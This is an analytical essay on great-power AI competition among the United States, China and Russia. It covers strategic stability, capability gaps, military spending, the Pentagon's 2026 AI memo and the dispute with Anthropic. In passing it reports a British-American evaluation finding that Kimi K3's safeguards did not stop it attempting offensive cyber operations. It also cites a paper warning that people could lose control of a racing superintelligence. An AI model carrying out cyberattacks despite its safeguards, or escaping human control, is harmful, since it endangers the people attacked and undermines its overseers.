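# Great-power competition in AI: the United States, China and Russia, and whether any one of them is a destabilising force

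## What the three states compete over and what "destabilising" means

The United States, China and Russia each treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of economic and military power, and each accuses the others of endangering peace by pursuing that power. American officials describe AI as a race their country has to win. Chinese officials complain that the United States is trying to hold back Chinese industry. Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". Because all three states have nuclear weapons, the dispute is about security as well as money.

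Whether any one of the three states is a destabilising force depends on what it has done and on what "destabilising" means. Some people mean only that a state has grown too strong or is an enemy. Others mean that its conduct makes war more likely, a claim we can test against evidence.

### Three contests under one name

The term "AI race" refers to at least three contests, and one sentence in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers them all. It says that the country with the biggest AI sector will write the standards that the rest of the world follows, and will also gain "broad economic and military benefits". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the sentence to argue against it.

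One contest is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the chips needed to train them. Companies do most of the competing, but governments can interfere with the hardware through export controls, which limit the sale or rental of advanced chips, chip-making tools or other technology to a foreign state. The American controls aim to keep frontier AI out of China's reach, and The Online Citizen's *Trump meets Xi in Beijing summit heavy on symbolism* (2026) reported that they were still in place in May 2026. Hardware is a better target for controls than ideas, because ideas spread to competitors. The American company OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, yet four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked on the same principle.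 Leads in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips, have lasted for decades, as Arbel and Tokson concede.

The three states also compete over military uses of AI. Most military AI does support work, such as sorting drone footage and satellite pictures, translating, planning supply runs and forecasting which engines will need repair. Some is used in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A state far behind in frontier models can still be a significant competitor in military AI. Krause, Peh and Warren, in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, describe Russian AI development as slow but credit Russia with some success in AI-enabled electronic warfare, which could help it target satellites.

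The three states also compete to sell their models and chips to other countries and to have their technical standards adopted there. In *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, James Lewis regards company revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success in AI.

The contests are linked, because sales pay for chips and a model built for office work can end up in a military headquarters. But they carry different dangers. Losing the chatbot market costs a country income and some influence, but gives it no reason to fire a missile. An argument that China's market share raises the danger of war therefore has to explain how one leads to the other.

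### From Project Maven to the summits of 2026

The military contest came into the open in 2017. That April, the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into intelligence work, beginning with software that picks out objects in video and imagery. In July, China published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to lead the world by 2030 and to put civilian advances to military use. Putin made his remark in September. Kania (2017), in *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution*, discussed the three events together that same month and thought major powers were unlikely to accept limits on capabilities they considered critical. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, gives more weight to Google researchers' publication in June 2017 of the transformer, the design from which today's general-purpose models descend.

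In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed how close a Chinese developer could still come to American models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. In Washington in September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed on a regular dialogue. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) expected it to begin by November. In November Putin joined Trump and Xi around the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. 中国网's *亚太经合组织第三十三次领导人非正式会议* (2026) described this as the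 first time the top leaders of the three countries had come together.

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed at the September summit to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This makes the term ambiguous, because researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

### Stability

The language of stability comes from nuclear strategy. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes the historian Benjamin Wilson, who thinks one could describe arms-control debates after 1960 largely as arguments over which policies stabilise and which destabilise. The economist Thomas Schelling, who published *The Strategy of Conflict* that year, illustrated instability with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot for fear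 that the other is about to.

Nuclear forces can put governments in that position. If one side's missiles could destroy the other's before launch, attacking first has real advantages, and each side knows that the other knows it. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first. Weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, contribute to it because their owner can wait without losing them. Waiting can still be difficult, however. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, points out that seemingly routine steps to ready forces for a possible war can interfere with leaders' political efforts to prevent it.

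Arms-race stability concerns peacetime and holds when neither side feels driven to build more weapons because the other has. Strategic stability is broader. It is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals, even hostile ones, have little reason to strike first or to build up arms quickly.

Acton (2013) argues in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same phenomenon on different timescales. In both, a state responds to the fear that a rival might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. It can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months, or build new warheads and mobile launchers over years. The Chinese defence minister Lin Biao raised China's alert level in October 1969 because he feared a Soviet attack. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that American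 officials had examined a plan for a first strike.

Acton argues that crisis stability matters even though, as critics have long objected, wars have political causes and do not break out because of the properties of missiles. Its proponents never thought it explained why states quarrel. They claim that once states have quarrelled badly enough, for whatever reason, it is much better if neither feels pressed to shoot first. Acton is more critical of the Cold War's mathematical models, which covered the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles but left out panic, bad advice and misperception. AI may affect both the technical and the human factors. Krause and colleagues cite recent analyses of Chinese publications that found fears that AI could undermine China's second-strike capability, its power to retaliate after an attack. They also raise the possibility that AI-enabled systems would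 be less averse to risk than human commanders.

Governments have never agreed on what "strategic stability" means. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a use of the term in a joint statement of June 1990. According to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a chapter from the Russian PIR Center, the statement tied the term closely to the technical question of first strikes. American officials have mostly kept to that narrow sense. Russian officials stretch the term to cover conventional forces and attempts to unsettle whole regions, a usage Acton compares to "diplomatic spackling paste". Many Chinese writers have doubted that the concept fits China's relations with the United States, because they think it requires a rough balance of power.

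The disagreement continued after the Beijing summit, where both governments agreed to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two official accounts. In Washington, "strategic stability" often implies reducing risk between rivals. The Chinese account added respect for China's "core interests", Taiwan first among them, while the White House fact sheet left Taiwan out. American support for Taiwan can therefore count as destabilising in Beijing's sense even when it gives nobody a reason to launch a missile. Such an accusation can't serve as evidence until we know which sense the accuser means.

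### Security dilemmas and revisionist states

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to defend itself make another less safe and lead it to respond. Similarly, a driver who buys a heavy car to protect the family makes every other driver a little less safe, and some of them buy heavy cars too, though nobody means any harm. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive equipment from offensive. Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI because software that spots a missile launcher in a satellite picture is as useful for planning a strike as for warning of one.

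The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less secure can strengthen deterrence, and that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in reply. But the rival's response can also leave both states worse off. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both sides suffered more without gaining a significant advantage.

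A revisionist state wants to change the distribution of territory, power or rules, while a status quo state is content to keep it. Some theorists find this distinction useless. John Mearsheimer's offensive realism, for example, treats every great power as a revisionist that seeks more power whenever it can get it. Even if the distinction holds, it describes a state's aims and not its methods, so a revisionist may pursue its aims by selling cheaper goods, and a status quo state may defend its position recklessly.

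### Is it an arms race?

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side's effort is largely a response to the other's. Two election campaigns are in an arms race if each keeps raising its advertising budget because the other has just done so. The phrase became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals were building warships against each other. Lewis observes that past arms races were easy to score because anyone could count battleships or missiles, but there is no such count for AI.

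*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a tank. Most of the people working on it have commercial aims, and a country that adopts it widely may gain more from higher productivity than from any weapon.

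Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI is too low for the competition to count as an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more nations of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign and defence policies, increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time. Competition between their militaries, not domestic politics, must cause the increase. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. Scharre allows that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on strength and entanglement, but not the one on spending. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development in 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview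 with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the military that learns to use the technology.

The argument from the nature of AI still looks sound. The argument from spending now looks weaker, at least for drones and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and the delivery of supplies under threat in fiscal year 2027, DefenseScoop reported, up from $13.4 billion for autonomous systems a year earlier. The categories do not match exactly, so these figures do not establish a fourfold rise. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The whole defence request was 42 per cent larger than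 the current year's budget, far above Wallace's threshold.

This is not yet an arms race on Wallace's terms. A request is not an appropriation, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) noted that most of the money for the autonomous warfare group depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that Congress might not pass. More importantly, an arms race requires at least two sides, and an American budget request does not show that Chinese outlays are rising abnormally at the same time or that each side is reacting to the other. The Pentagon's stated reason was that drones are reshaping the battlefield, which points at least as much to recent wars as to anything China has bought. The sensible position, which Hatz also finds in the literature, is that AI as a whole is not an arms race but could contain one in its military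 applications.

Competition in military AI is dangerous even if it is not an arms race. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes it better, and worries most about speed. If one side automates to react faster, the other may feel it has to follow, and both may end up with less control over their own forces and no lasting advantage.

### Five tests of a state's conduct

The definitions above suggest five questions to ask about what a state does with AI.

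1. Does its conduct give a rival reason to strike first? It would if AI helped the state to find and destroy the rival's nuclear forces, or if the rival came to believe that it soon would. The belief is enough. Krause and colleagues stress that perceived advantages can drive decisions as much as real ones, and cite the argument that a mistaken sense of advantage encouraged Russia to invade Ukraine.

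2. Does it drive rivals' build-ups? The rivals must be reacting to this state in particular. Weapons they would have bought anyway do not count against it.

3. Does it raise the risk of accident or misread signals? Kania gave the example of an algorithm that misidentifies an object in a satellite image and so feeds a false threat into a commander's picture of events. Haste makes such errors likelier. Before a V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed in April 2000 and killed 19 people, its developers, under pressure of schedule, had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic effect that brought it down.

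4. Does it weaken shared limits? A state can do this by breaking a limit or walking out of one, and also by refusing to join, if the refusal leaves others unwilling to bind themselves. The limits are thin to begin with: the Belfer Center group found no global agreement on military AI, only a patchwork of non-binding frameworks.

5. Does it use AI in force or coercion, or spread it to those who do? Arbel and Tokson observe that both Russia and Ukraine field drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The technology on the two sides may be much alike, but Russia invaded and Ukraine did not, so the answer has to take account of what the force is for.

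Questions 4 and 5 go beyond Acton's definition of instability, which counts only fear of a rival's first use of nuclear weapons, so Acton would object that this list is too broad. That is a fair objection to the terminology, but a state that uses AI to help conquer a neighbour is endangering peace in any ordinary sense, and a list without question 5 would leave that out. The objection does mean that the answers must be kept separate, because a bad record on coercion is no evidence that a state has given anyone a reason to use nuclear weapons first.

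The tests also distinguish between being powerful, being hostile and being destabilising, which people tend to conflate in political argument. A large lead in commercial AI makes a state powerful but may not threaten any other state's missiles. Russia is hostile to the United States, but if AI improved Russia's early-warning systems, its leaders would, according to Krause and colleagues, regard their arsenal as less vulnerable. They would then have less reason to fire in haste, provided that the system works. A state can also be destabilising while intending only to defend itself, because a rival may see its missile shield as a means of intercepting any missiles that survived a first strike.

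Every answer should also consider whether the danger would remain if that state alone behaved differently. When everyone at a concert is standing, one person who sits down only loses the view, so it makes little sense to blame that person for the standing crowd. An invasion, by contrast, would not happen if the invader stayed at home. This check can mislead where causes overlap. Suppose two states each do enough to keep a third building weapons. The third would continue if either one stopped, so the check would wrongly clear both, even though together they are responsible for the whole build-up.

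No one can test how the competition would have gone if one state had behaved better, but the order of events offers some evidence. China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI in 2017, five years before the American chip controls. The controls therefore cannot have created that ambition, though they may have changed how China pursues it and how urgently.

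## How far apart the three states are in AI

Nine years after China announced that ambition, the best AI models are still American, the best Chinese ones trail them by some months, and Russia is out of contention. The gap in computing power is far wider, with about seven times as much in the United States as in China. Military adoption is the hardest to compare because only the United States publishes much about it.

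### The lag in models

Journalists often give the American lead as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 per cent in the spring of 2026, down from at least 17.5 per cent in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put it at 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave around 3 per cent in October. Bloomberg's average for the previous year was 10 to 15 per cent, so it must measure the lead differently from Stanford, and its higher June figure does not mean that China had fallen back since the spring.

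A percentage is also an odd way to express such a lead. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores like chess ratings, in which only the differences are meaningful. On a score of 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, so users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, users' preferences would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent.

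Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

To work out a lag, analysts first give each model a single score. Epoch AI and CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, both borrow a method from the design of exams, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ that attempts a task of difficulty δ succeeds with probability

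p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability matches a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

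The analyst then finds when the best American model passed the Chinese model's score. The best score jumps when a company releases a new model, so the answer is usually a range. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, K3 scored above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and below Anthropic's Fable 5, then 37 days old. The lag was therefore 1.2 to 1.6 months, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The lag is longer on other measures.

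| Chinese model | Yardstick | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch AI's index, as scaling01 calculated it | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index falls on office-style agent work and short programming problems, at which K3 is very good. Epoch AI's index gives more credit for hard problems, and on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, K3 was still behind an OpenAI model seven months older. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two months. DeepSeek reported tests on which its model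 did well, while CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, included some that no developer could have trained on, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions reduce the concern that CAISI, as part of the US government, might be biased against a Chinese model.

No single figure is very precise. scaling01 puts K3 at 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90 per cent range of 153.9 to 158.2. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so that range spans nearly four months of progress. Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after K3's launch, was defensible for some kinds of work but wrong for AI in general.

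Averages can also hide the abilities that matter most for security. Kimi K3 beat every rival at designing web pages, but it was well behind the strongest models at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

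Unreleased models also complicate the comparison. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so a lag measured from announcement dates leaves out those weeks. scaling01 also distinguishes the usual, backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, which is how long the side that is behind will take to match today's best model. For Mythos Preview, the forecasts range from about eight and a half months, if the fastest Chinese labs keep up their pace, to eleven months on the overall Chinese trend. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models, including GPT-6, when K3 came out. GPT-6 has since been released. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too. The public rankings may therefore not reflect what either government can use in private.

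The lag may now be growing. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its late-November target for releasing its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This was partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on distillation. It can help developers stay close to the leader, but it is hard to see how it could help them overtake it.

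### Computing power, money and people

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries, including Russia, share the remaining 18 per cent.

AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output in H100-equivalents will be 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds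 data to the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. Huawei does better at wiring chips together. One of its systems links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72.

These are outside estimates, and those for China are less certain than those for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is based partly on satellite images and a model that infers the site's power from its cooling equipment.

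Smuggling makes China's computing power hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. Even at the top of the smuggling range, the United States would have roughly four times as much as China. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which a count by location leaves out. An American rule that took effect on 19 November now requires licences for large amounts of such access.

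China can be only months behind with so few chips because training one excellent model takes a small share of the world's computing power, especially for a developer who can learn from others' work. Running millions of copies of it takes far more. As scaling01 points out, in a real conflict it would matter how many copies each side could run and how fast. The lag in months therefore understates the American advantage in tasks that need many copies at once, such as reading a whole country's intercepted messages.

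China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, while Russia generated roughly a quarter of the American total. A country with spare power can use less efficient chips, such as Huawei's at Horinger, which need about 2.1 kilowatts to match the processing of one H100. For now, the United States has 5,427 data centres by Stanford HAI's count, more than ten times as many as any other country. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the leading chips inside them, so the American lead in hardware depends on an island that China claims.

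Private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, The Next Web reported from the Stanford index. This 23-fold gap overstates the difference in funding because, as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* points out, private investment excludes the state guidance funds through which Chinese authorities back favoured industries. But the revenue gap is also large, with China's six leading AI companies earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

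The figures on talent are mixed. China files 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patents and publishes more papers than any other country, but other inventors cite American patents more. Stanford counted 50 notable models from American organisations and 30 from Chinese ones, as reported in Caixin Global (2026). The flow of AI specialists into the United States has fallen by 89 per cent. This is a concern for a country that has relied on immigrant researchers, although it does not mean that those already there have left.

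### Is China running the same race?

Some analysts think this comparison measures the wrong contest. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts American bets on artificial general intelligence with a Chinese interest in practical uses. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to constraints on Chinese industry and to Beijing's policy. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private, while many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

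China has dozens of serious AI developers, while the United States has a handful. One of them, the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June 2026, the model was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, and Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported that Chinese labs were increasingly winning customers abroad because they charge less. China is also far ahead in installing industrial robots, accounting for 54 per cent of the world's new ones in 2024, according to CIW.

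The "multiple races" view is right about prices and robots, but it doesn't describe the ambitions of the leading Chinese labs well. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was by far the largest open-weight model when it appeared. Z.ai designed its delayed flagship to be slightly larger. Companies content with cheap, adequate models do not build on that scale. China seems to be competing with the United States on capability as well as pursuing low prices and robots, and it has fewer chips. We can't tell how much the two countries' approaches would still differ if Chinese developers could buy all the chips they wanted.

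### Where Russia stands

Russia hardly figures in these comparisons. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranked it 31st of 83 countries in 2024. Russian companies build their own models, such as Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, but neither has come near the frontier. The gap in chips is wider. Mikron, the largest Russian chip-maker, worked at 90 to 180 nanometres when the United States sanctioned it in 2022. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer works at about 7 nanometres, and a smaller figure means denser and more capable chips.

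But Russia can also use foreign models. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A Russian agency with enough hardware could download and run K3, which is far better than any Russian model. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A chip shortage would limit how many copies Russia could run, so open models narrow its lag in quality more than in quantity.

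### What the armed forces have

Military comparisons rest on much weaker evidence. The American figures, such as the $53.6 billion request for drones and autonomy, are official and fairly detailed. China publishes a total defence budget with no line for AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used Chinese procurement notices from 2020 to estimate that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old and omits unpublished contracts, so comparing it with the latest American request would greatly exaggerate the gap. Russia classifies much of its military budget.

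Total military spending gives a rough sense of scale. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put it at $997 billion for the United States in 2024, $314 billion for China and $149 billion for Russia. The last two are estimates, and a dollar buys more soldiers and drones in Russia than in the United States.

Funding requests also don't show how many weapons are in use. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly fielded only hundreds. China displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade showed that these machines exist, but not that ordinary units can use them while an enemy jams their radios, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

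Russia, by contrast, has little frontier AI but a great deal of practice using AI in war. A drone that has to recognise a lorry and follow it needs only a small model on a cheap chip, so being years behind in chatbots is not much of a handicap. The war in Ukraine gives Russian developers combat footage to train on, operators who report what failed, and an opponent who forces them to adapt, a combination no test range offers. Ukraine has been learning from the same war. Russia's practice also makes up for only part of its lag, because it does not help with sifting satellite pictures of a whole continent or finding flaws in software at scale, both of which take computing power that Russia lacks.

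### Leaders and laggards

Russia is the one of the three that invaded a neighbour, even though it ranks last on nearly every measure of AI here. By the fifth test, which concerns force and coercion, a cheap drone used by an aggressor matters more than a frontier model used in an office. The state that is behind may even be the more dangerous one in a crisis, because leaders who expect to fall further behind may prefer to act early, or to field systems before testing them properly.

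The United States leads on most measures, but under the five tests a lead does not by itself make a state destabilising. A leading state can take longer to test its weapons and can wait out a false alarm, though it won't necessarily do either.

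## The case that the United States is the destabilising force

The United States has a large enough lead in AI to move more slowly, but critics say it has chosen not to. They argue that the leading state sets the pace, so its rivals have to keep up whether or not they want to compete. They add that Washington has declared dominance its aim and loosened the rules that used to slow it down.

### The accusers

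At the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and of building it into everything from ballistic missiles to everyday software, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He warned that Beijing would not let any country dominate the field and that its control over rare earths could hold back American military AI. Gao is a commentator and does not speak for the Chinese government. His remark about rare earths also seems inconsistent with his complaint about domination, since it hints that China could use coercion itself.

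Russia has complained more about influence than about war. Putin told a conference in Moscow in November 2023 that a Western monopoly in AI would be unacceptable and dangerous for Russia, largely because Western models ignore Russian culture. That may be a good reason to build a Russian chatbot, but it has little to do with the risk of war.

Western critics of American policy have less reason to exaggerate, and they make a more careful argument. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that if the United States races to build superintelligence, China might win, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. They think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, the United States risks provoking the race it says it has to win. The size of Kimi K3 suggests that at least one Chinese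 company is more ambitious than this, though the Chinese government may not share that ambition.

Rendall and colleagues do not treat the American ambition as Trump's alone. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches people at most mental work.

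### Dominance as a declared aim

The critics' best evidence is what the American government has published. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement from Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan likens competition in AI to the space race, which the United States won.

Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing. If one state gets ahead, its rivals will catch up a few months later, so it could win a military race permanently only by disabling the loser for good, through conquest or the threat of annihilation. They allow that American officials may not have thought that far ahead.

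"Dominance" could also have a much milder meaning, as when a company talks of dominating its market. Much of the plan is industrial policy, with one of its three parts on innovation and another on infrastructure such as data centres. China's 2017 plan also aimed to lead the world. But Chinese military planners have to prepare for the worst, so they can't assume that the American president meant only commercial dominance.

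### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The milder reading is harder to apply to a military document. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The memo orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and refers in passing to "the AI arms race", taking its existence for granted.

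It starts seven projects. Some are administrative, such as giving the department's three million staff access to leading AI models. Others are closer to combat. One develops AI agents for every stage "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A project on deterrence is meant to replace "static postures" with "dynamic pressure", a phrase that is unlikely to reassure foreign planners.

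The memo is most open to criticism for its instructions on delays. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The armed forces should have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Officials will rank projects by speed and impact, and a military exercise that makes no real use of AI may have its funding reviewed.

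The memo's most quoted claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson read "alignment" in its AI research sense of getting a model to do what its makers and users intend. The memo does not define the word, however, and officials also use it to mean agreement between offices. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* paraphrases the claim more loosely, as a preference for moving imperfectly over moving too slowly.

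On either reading, the sentence is too general to be good advice, because the memo applies Hegseth's trade-off whether or not there is time to correct a model's mistakes. The trade-off is sensible for work like translating supply documents, where someone can correct a bad translation and waiting a year for a better model would hold up a lot of work. It is reckless for work like reading radar tracks, where there may be no time to correct a mistake.

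### The dispute with Anthropic

The memo also gave officials 180 days to add an "any lawful use" clause to every contract for AI services. This requirement brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, had put Claude on classified government networks before any other frontier model. But it kept contractual prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these terms, and the dates of the dispute, from a later court opinion.

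On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it and gave the company six months to hand over its work, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours its rival OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

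In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Former officials and military leaders, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, called this "a category error" in a letter quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the armed forces to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

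Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 26 March it won a temporary order from Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco against one designation. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

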